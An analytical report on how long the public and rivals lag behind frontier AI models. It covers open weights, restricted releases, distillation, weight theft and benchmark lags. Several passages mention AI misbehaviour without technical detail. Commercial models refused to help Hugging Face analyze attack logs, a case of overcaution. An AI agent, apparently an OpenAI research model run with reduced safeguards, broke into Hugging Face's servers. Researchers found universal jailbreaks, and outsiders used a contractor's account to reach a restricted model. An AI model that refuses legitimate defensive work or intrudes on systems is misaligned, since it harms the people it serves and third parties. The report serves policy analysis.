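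Several pressures had built up by then. American software companies were losing sales, and researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, 167 of which used strong ciphers. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish a cipher he had written, had persuaded a federal judge and then an appeals panel that the export rules violated freedom of speech. By the time the new rules came out, the appeals court had agreed to rehear the case. Online shopping probably mattered as well, because merchants needed customers abroad to trust their websites.

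### Who gave way, and to what

| | Who decided | Main pressures | Could it have been reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate civilian GPS, 2000 | The president, on the Pentagon's advice | Correction services, a growing industry | Yes, while satellites still had the feature |
| Commercial internet traffic, 1991–1995 | NSF and Congress | Private networks that bypassed the backbone | Barely, once private companies owned the lines |
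| Strong encryption exports, 1996–2000 | The president and the Commerce Department | Foreign products, software companies, lawsuits | Only for new products from American companies |

The downing of the Korean airliner is the best-known pressure in these cases and probably the weakest. It strengthened an existing commitment, and the government still went ahead with selective availability seven years later. Correction stations, private exchanges and foreign software mattered much more because they let people get around the restrictions. They left the government with restrictions that hurt it politically but no longer stopped the people it most wanted to stop. Reaching that point took about ten years with GPS and only a few with the internet.

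The government also gave up control more easily when it had a substitute. The Pentagon could block GPS regionally, and the universities no longer needed NSF's backbone. The NSA had looked for other ways to read messages, and documents that its contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a program costing about $250 million a year to weaken or get around commercial encryption. The government kept control where it had no substitute, as with the military GPS signal. Surveyors could use that signal for years, but the Pentagon began encrypting it in 1994, and other countries' armed forces have since needed American approval to use it.

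The three openings differed most in how easily the government could take them back. The government kept control of the GPS satellites, so it could have switched selective availability on again at any time, much as an AI developer can withdraw access to a closed model. Pace and colleagues had warned that switching it back on would be politically difficult once airlines and shipping companies relied on the better signal. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, the government gave up the option in 2007, when it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature.

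Once encryption software had spread, nobody could recall it. Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law requiring encryption software to give the government a way to read encrypted data, but he dropped the idea within weeks. The law would not have bound foreign programmers, and people could have kept using the versions they already had.

Many websites and browsers kept accepting the weak export-grade keys for years after the government abandoned the policy that created them. Fifteen years after that change, in 2015, researchers found that an attacker could trick some browsers into using these keys, and could then break a website's key with about $100 of rented computing time. The weakness affected Americans as well as foreigners.

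## How AI models reach outsiders through release, copying and theft

The US government decided when the public could have accurate GPS and strong encryption, but developers usually decide who can have their AI models. They can keep a model secret, give it away, or choose one of several options in between. Outsiders can get around that decision by distilling the model, which means training their own model on its answers, or by stealing its weights.

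| Route | What the outsider gets | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Answers, subject to the developer's safeguards | Yes, by closing the account |
| Restricted release | Answers, sometimes with fewer safeguards, for chosen users only | Yes |
| Published weights | The whole model, which the outsider can alter | No |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, added to a model the outsider already has | No, but the developer can cut off the supply of answers |
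| Theft | The whole model, without instructions or updates | No |

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full weights in November, 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). In August, two computer scientists from Brown University had already published a model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The staged release delayed most people by about nine months, and anyone with some skill and $50,000 by about six.

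Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Later that year Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. DeepSeek announced its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed the first widely sold reasoning model. The same day, DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, and six smaller models it had distilled from R1.

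Moonshot AI started selling access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven companies were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 connected AI chips, so for most people the public lag ended when they could rent it. Moonshot has since followed the same pattern with the model's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights Raschka dates to November 4 in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

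Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, was the first of these companies since OpenAI in 2019 to hold back weights because of the danger they posed. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Until then, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios also reports that Z.ai had trained the model on such tasks, so the company presumably expected some improvement, but it writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that these abilities developed faster than it expected.

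noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights to August 25, three days early. That would make the safety delay eleven days, the same as Moonshot's ordinary gap between selling access and publishing. The license adds one condition to the usual permissive terms. A company that hosts the model for others and has revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. This affects a few giant cloud providers and no criminals, and a smaller version of the model came out without even that condition.

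Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control GLM-5.3 after publication. In October, researchers at Epoch AI tested one consequence, summarized in the organization's *Open-weight models*. Firefox's developers publish code fixes before the finished update reaches users, and anyone can read a fix to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A delay in August could not have protected against this, because an attacker can use the model on every new fix for as long as users are slow to update.

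Z.ai is releasing its next model, GLM-5.4, more slowly. It opened the model to subscribers of its coding service on November 23, and Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that general access for programmers would follow a safety evaluation. That access began by December 2, according to Sina Tech's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Z.ai said it planned to publish the weights "responsibly" but gave no date.

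### Why companies give weights away

In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defense of open models. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, ranks it among the clearest explanations of the strategy. Meta made its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it little revenue. It also wanted to avoid building its products on a competitor's closed system, as it had done on Apple's phones.

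Chinese developers had a more practical reason. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, also by Lambert, argues that most of them share OpenAI and Anthropic's basic strategy of building the best model they can. They published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from programmers in California who would otherwise not have tried a Chinese product.

Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have built. Moonshot can keep selling its own access while those companies spread the model.

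Customers who hold their own copy of an open model don't risk having it switched off, as users of a closed model do. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes Z.ai as using this advantage to market its June model, after what the newsletter calls an American ban interrupted access to Claude Fable 5. In exchange, customers have to handle the hardware, maintenance and safety work themselves.

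Companies will find it easier to keep publishing model weights if hosting companies pay them. Moonshot's licenses suggest that it wants more of the money made from its models. For Kimi K2 in 2025, it asked only that very large users display the model's name. For K3, any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Z.ai has also found a way to earn from its published weights. Yicai reported in October that Amazon's cloud service would share revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai according to use.

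Chinese politics also favors openness for now. Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July. Interconnects takes this as a sign that his government doesn't yet see serious danger in current models. The same week, Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models to itself, announced that it would publish the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

But the companies with the strongest models have mostly not published their weights. OpenAI and Google offer some open-weight models but reserve their best systems for paying customers. Meta had done more than anyone to popularize open weights, yet its leading model in July 2026, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed. Publishing seems to suit a company that is behind, short of chips or earning its money elsewhere. A Chinese developer that took the lead and had enough chips to serve its customers would have much the same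 reasons as OpenAI to stop publishing. So open-weight models will probably keep appearing somewhat behind the frontier. A rule that forced one company to stop would give the others more to gain from publishing.

The United States could make publishing less rewarding by keeping Chinese models out of its market. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut them off from American business without a license. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so by October 2026. American industry is divided. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models too soon. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone who runs such models. OpenAI's Dean Ball argued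 that open models slow AI development by reducing what the leading laboratories can earn and reinvest.

### Letting in selected users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it generally. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In February, OpenAI had started a program that gave verified security professionals more freedom to use its models for security work.

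These access restrictions have become permanent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which by August required organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Anthropic still had two lines in November, when it introduced Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2, which is on general sale.

The Mythos restriction gave defenders an advantage for at least four months, and probably longer for more difficult attacks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 in August. By this measure, an open-weight model caught up in a little over four months. But CyberGym makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the leading models than it is, because those models now all score near the top of the test. On ExploitBench,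 where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54%, while Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 78%.

Outsiders can also get into a model that is open only to selected users. According to press reports in April, members of a private online forum used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

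Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders. In July an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, which it had been running in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible. Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyze records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff instead analyzed them with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence in-house. This is a single incident, and nobody has measured how often refusals block legitimate work. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open-weight model ready as a fallback.

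The same willingness makes GLM-5.2 useful to attackers. The nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Closed models are also vulnerable. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards on almost any subject, in models from xAI and Google, but a developer can fix a closed model for all its users at once.

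The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. As of early August it reportedly did not cover open-weight models, which a government can do nothing about after release. In July the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks the flaws AI finds and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It has begun taking reports but has published no figures on how many flaws have been repaired as a result. Repairs matter more than discoveries, because a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

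### Training on another model's answers

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The technique is ordinary. DeepSeek, for example, made its six smaller versions of R1 by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had written. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

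Training a model on a small number of good answers from another model can improve it a lot. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's first reasoning model on some competition mathematics. But Alibaba's model had already learned the mathematics in its original training, and the solutions mainly trained it to work through problems at length.

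OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and said Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million of them. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organizations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic made further allegations in October.

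If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 learned from about 14.8 trillion tokens of text, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale therefore can't replace the basic training that gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the chips. It would, however, provide a very large supply of data for the later stage, in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Kimi K3's output, the 32 billion tokens would cost about half a million dollars.

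In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked in the newsletter article *Keeping up with the GPTs* whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier through means such as distillation and talent. Observers differed somewhat on how much distillation had contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Interconnects concluded that it had contributed relatively little at most, because the model was too strong and Moonshot had made too many technical advances of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, called the model "somewhat distilled" and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Both were judging from the finished model, and a model's scores don't show how its makers trained it.

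Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its score on ExploitBench more than doubled, with all the improvement coming from the later stage of training. A competitor's answers would be most useful at that stage, but Z.ai also had its own exercises for the model to practice on, and the results would look much the same whether or not it used a competitor's answers.

In October, Anthropic responded partly with technical measures. Zhou describes a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which they could do to make Claude reveal its reasoning in a form suitable for training. The company also separated its models from one another more strictly. The federal government still had no comprehensive policy on distillation.

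In late November The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that these blocks, together with the new rule on renting chips abroad, were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If Chinese models do fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much distillation had helped them, because the blocks and the chip rule arrived within weeks of each other. Moonshot's forecast covers only the loss of chips, which suggests that it worries more about that than about losing distillation.

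### Stolen weights

A thief who takes the weights gets every ability the model has, including any the developer never sold, and can train away the safeguards. But the thief doesn't get the next version or the methods used to make the model. Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of those methods.

Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection, which many offices have. A developer can make this harder by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, the same copy would take 18 days, and someone might notice the transfer before it finished.

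In the known cases, either people who already had a model's weights leaked them, or thieves took something other than weights. Llama leaked in 2023 through the program that gave researchers access to it, and in January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's models. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal message system in 2023 but not into the systems where it builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. He had taken designs for the chips and software in Google's AI data centers.

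No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of its best model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that stole a model would use it secretly, as codebreaking agencies use their methods, and the developer might not know. A successful theft would shorten the rival lag to almost nothing but would not change the public lag, since the thief would have no more reason than the owner to publish the model.

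### Whom does withholding delay?

Daniel Commey's paper asks what a developer achieves by keeping a model from people who have other ways of getting something similar. He divides them into sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, and defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers. Each group has a constant chance per unit of time of getting an adequate substitute, whether by building it, stealing it, distilling it, buying access through a middleman or downloading a foreign model. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is

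1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey sets the adversaries' rate at 0.95 and the defenders' at 0.70, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. He chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

| Time since the developer withheld the model | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 5 points |
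| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 11 points |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

Commey proves that withholding a capability gives adversaries more time with it than defenders, on average, if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. The size of the advantage depends on the discount rate. At Commey's rate of 35% a year, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years with the capability and defenders get 1.90, a difference of a little over two months.

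Publishing the weights would help defenders catch up, but it would also arm the 39% of adversaries who would not have had a substitute after a year. To compare the two effects, Commey multiplies the share of each group still without a substitute by how useful the model would be to it. His baseline sets that usefulness at 1.10 for an adversary and 0.95 for a defender. After a year, the benefit of having published is 1.10 × 0.387 = 0.43 for adversaries and 0.95 × 0.497 = 0.47 for defenders. After three months, it is 0.87 for adversaries and 0.80 for defenders. With these figures, publishing helps adversaries more for the first seven months and defenders more after that, although adversaries find substitutes faster throughout.

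Some people, whom Commey calls opportunistic attackers, would never have got a substitute for a withheld model. They include bored teenagers and petty criminals. Withholding works almost perfectly against them, so they gain the model's full value when a developer publishes it. Publishing is also irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds a model can still publish it later if withholding turns out to be a mistake.

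Commey builds these costs into a larger model with four policies. The developer can keep the model closed, give it to selected defenders for a period and then publish it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any safeguards. He assumes that skilled users can remove the safeguards and that casual users mostly don't. In his baseline, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years. Publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, and keeping the model closed is a distant third. The length of the head start partly reflects the two-year maximum Commey set, and he warns against treating it as a recommendation.

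He then tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Publishing at once with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, staying closed in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations he tried, not probabilities. Staying closed was best in 32% of cases when he let the assumptions vary more widely, and in 8% when he narrowed them. The results depended heavily on the amount of petty misuse. Staying closed was best in 2.5% of cases when petty misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest. People who expect a lot of petty misuse and people who expect little can therefore both use the model to support their views.

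The part about head starts is more useful, because it can be applied to real decisions. A head start works only if defenders finish putting the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders finish at a rate μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. Z.ai's two weeks would then have had a 9% chance of working. Even if its partners had needed only a month on average, the chance would have been 36%. A six-month head start, at Commey's rates, works 60% of the time, and no head start however long can do better than 72%, because adversaries sometimes get there first. Two weeks may have been long enough to test the model's safeguards, but it was far too short to protect much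 software.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes a constant chance of getting a substitute, which implies that 8% of adversaries have one within the first month. That seems too high for an ability nobody else has yet, unless they steal it, and too low for the month when a strong open-weight model comes out. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders get substitutes independently of each other. But one of the main ways to get a substitute is to download a foreign model, and both groups can do that on the same day.

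If adversaries and defenders obtain substitutes independently, there is a 30% chance that after a year a given adversary has one and a given defender doesn't. Suppose instead that 0.60 (an invented figure) of each group's yearly rate comes from foreign releases that reach both at once. The shares in the table stay the same, but the chance that only the adversary has the model falls to 15%. Defenders would still need the hardware and staff to use it. But as more substitutes come from published weights, withholding a model favors adversaries less, and its effect on everyone depends more on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

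## How many months open-weight AI trails the best closed models

Keeping a dangerous model closed delays attackers only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable one. Recent estimates of that delay range from two to ten months. They differ mostly because researchers choose different tests and count the months differently.

### How to date a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on some scale of ability, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the days between the two releases. The result depends on which scale they use.

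Estimates of the lag vary with the index and with the treatment of small score differences. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and put Llama 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI calculated it in September 2026, GPT-4o scores a fraction of a point lower than Llama. The first closed model to score higher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, so the lag is 33 days. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at zero because the difference between Llama's and Claude's scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 34 days behind on the ECI.

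The table uses the September ECI scores and makes no allowance for near-ties. It covers eight models, each of which was the best open-weight model available when its developer published it.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | First closed model with a higher score | Lag at release | Points behind the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days | 1 |
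| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 34 days | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3 | 100 days | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 | 204 days | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 144 days | 5 |

Small errors in the scores can change these lags a lot. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146.1, with a 90% interval that reaches 147.5. At 147.5 it would have beaten o3, and its lag would have been 149 days instead of 204.

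### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the lag in general ability. The first covered January 2023 to October 2025. For each score that open-weight models had reached, Epoch AI measured how much earlier a closed model had reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI reported as about three months.

The second estimate covered January to May 2026 and used a different method. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last day when the best closed model scored no higher. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores was eight points. But the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take them about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

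Near-ties explain most of the difference. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model can count as level with one that is probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

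The last month is within the margin of error, since the 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at the trend rate. It also reflects how uneven progress has been. Kimi K2.6 came out 7.6 points behind the best closed model, or six and a half months at the trend rate. But closed models hardly improved between August and mid-November 2025, and then Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained almost three points. It was the first closed model to score above Kimi K2.6, and it came out only five months earlier. If Gemini 3 Pro counts as nearly tied with Kimi K2.6, the lag is measured from GPT-5.2 Pro in December and is a little over four months.

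The rule for near-ties makes the lag look shorter when testing is poor, because the less precisely Epoch AI knows an open-weight model's score, the more closed models it could plausibly match. Four months is a fair estimate of when an open-weight model becomes hard to distinguish from an older closed one, but six or seven months is a better estimate of when it is probably as good.

### How the lag grows between releases

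The lag also depends on the day someone measures it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. On December 3, 29 days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Anthropic had raised the top score from 337 to 368 in the meantime with Fable 5.2, which widened the gap in points but didn't affect the lag in days.

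Every leading open-weight model falls behind by one more day each day until a better one replaces it. Suppose each new leader is *L* days behind at release and the next one arrives *I* days later. The lag climbs from *L* to *L* + *I* and then drops back, so its average is

L + I/2

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after Kimi K3. If a new leading open-weight model came out every 100 days, each 64 days behind the best closed models at release, the lag would grow from 64 days to 164 before the next release and average 114. The real interval between leading models was shorter, because other developers released strong models between the two Kimi releases. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, names Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the developers Moonshot overtook.

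The lag is smallest on release day, so a figure announced then understates the average. Epoch AI's daily average avoids this problem. The formula also shows that less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came just as close to the frontier. With six months between releases, a release-day lag of 64 days would mean an average of about five months. Releases could become less frequent if the new limits on chips and distillation slow Chinese developers down.

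Franzen reports that Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. That was 52 days after Fable 5.1, and the weights became available 12 days later, for a total lag of 64 days.

These figures measure the lag only for scores that open-weight models have already reached, so they don't predict when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2. The lags for scores not yet reached could turn out longer or shorter.

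### The American and Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so people often use the open-weight lag as China's lag, but the two differ slightly. In May 2026 the best Chinese model on the ECI was Qwen3.7-Max, from a line whose weights Alibaba had usually not released. Counting it shortens China's lag that month by about three weeks.

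Leaving out Chinese models makes a much bigger difference. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on December 1. Raschka put it 175 days behind the best closed models, level with Claude Fable 5 from June. Americans who had to avoid Chinese models would therefore have been about six months behind in early December instead of three.

Kimi K3 prompted the most dramatic claims about the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after its launch and noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. On Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building websites. But it was five points behind Fable 5 on the ECI, and the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K3 had come out in March, so closed models still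 led by several months in general ability.

### Hacking and other long tasks

Governments have tested AI models for hacking more carefully than for any other dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

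The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

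AISI's estimate for hacking is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 was catching up with the closed models of February. In April, AISI measured some of its largest jumps, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that the new figures don't show how soon open-weight models will match those two.

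Tests of Kimi K3 later in July suggested that they had not. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the tests and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, the strongest American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

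Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who made seven attempts with Kimi K3 would have about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%). Open-weight models are cheaper to run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved one task every time, at average costs of $15.17 and $6.12 respectively, which AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices. Lower prices can make up for some unreliability by letting attackers try more often. AISI's network had no defenders, though, and repeated attempts would help less against a real company, where failures might set off alarms.

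In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months for general ability, but the difference may come partly from how Epoch AI treats near-ties, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models are especially bad at hacking.

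In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark connected AISI's results to a broader suspicion that open-weight models look strong on the surface but generalize less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The network results fit it, but AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Outside hacking, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

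### Questions that leak

A developer can train a model on published test questions, or very similar ones, and raise its score without making it much more useful. If companies that are behind do this more, the lag would look shorter than it is.

The estimate of eight to ten months comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks and applies to the eight whose questions are private. On benchmarks with public questions, the lag was four to six months. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each score and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave them about 110 measurements.

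The difference probably overstates the effect of leaked questions. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese models, so that the questions don't reach the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some private questions may have reached closed developers, which would inflate their models' scores. Luck also favors closed models, because testers usually try more of them and the first model to pass a given score is more likely to have scored well by chance.

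The US government has a cleaner comparison because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers. It also reproduced some of the developer's published results to rule out errors in its setup. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines 15 benchmarks using a method from school testing, which estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every question. The chance that a model answers correctly is

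1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI converts the results into a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. A model with a 50% chance on a question would have a 91% chance if it were 400 points better. The scale lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, and it gives very easy tests less influence on the ranking.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the general ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On hacking alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI had earlier judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, and the September ECI scores put that model's lag at eight and a half months.

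Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, which would mean a lag of at most two months. CAISI tested this claim with PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6.

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
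| PortBench (unpublished) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |

Scores near the top of a test bunch together, so odds give a fairer comparison than the raw gaps, which look much larger on the unpublished test. If the scores are treated as chances of success, GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times as high on the unpublished one. The ratios were 2.8 and 5.6 for Mythos Preview, and about 2.2 on both tests for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 therefore did worse on the unpublished test relative to two of the three American models, but not relative to Opus 4.8. Leaked questions probably explain some of the difference, and GPT-5.5 may be better at translating programs.

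### Distilled and unreleased models

Distillation can also make an open-weight model look stronger on general tests than on the tasks governments worry about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explains Kimi K3's uneven results. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude Fable's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but very little hacking.

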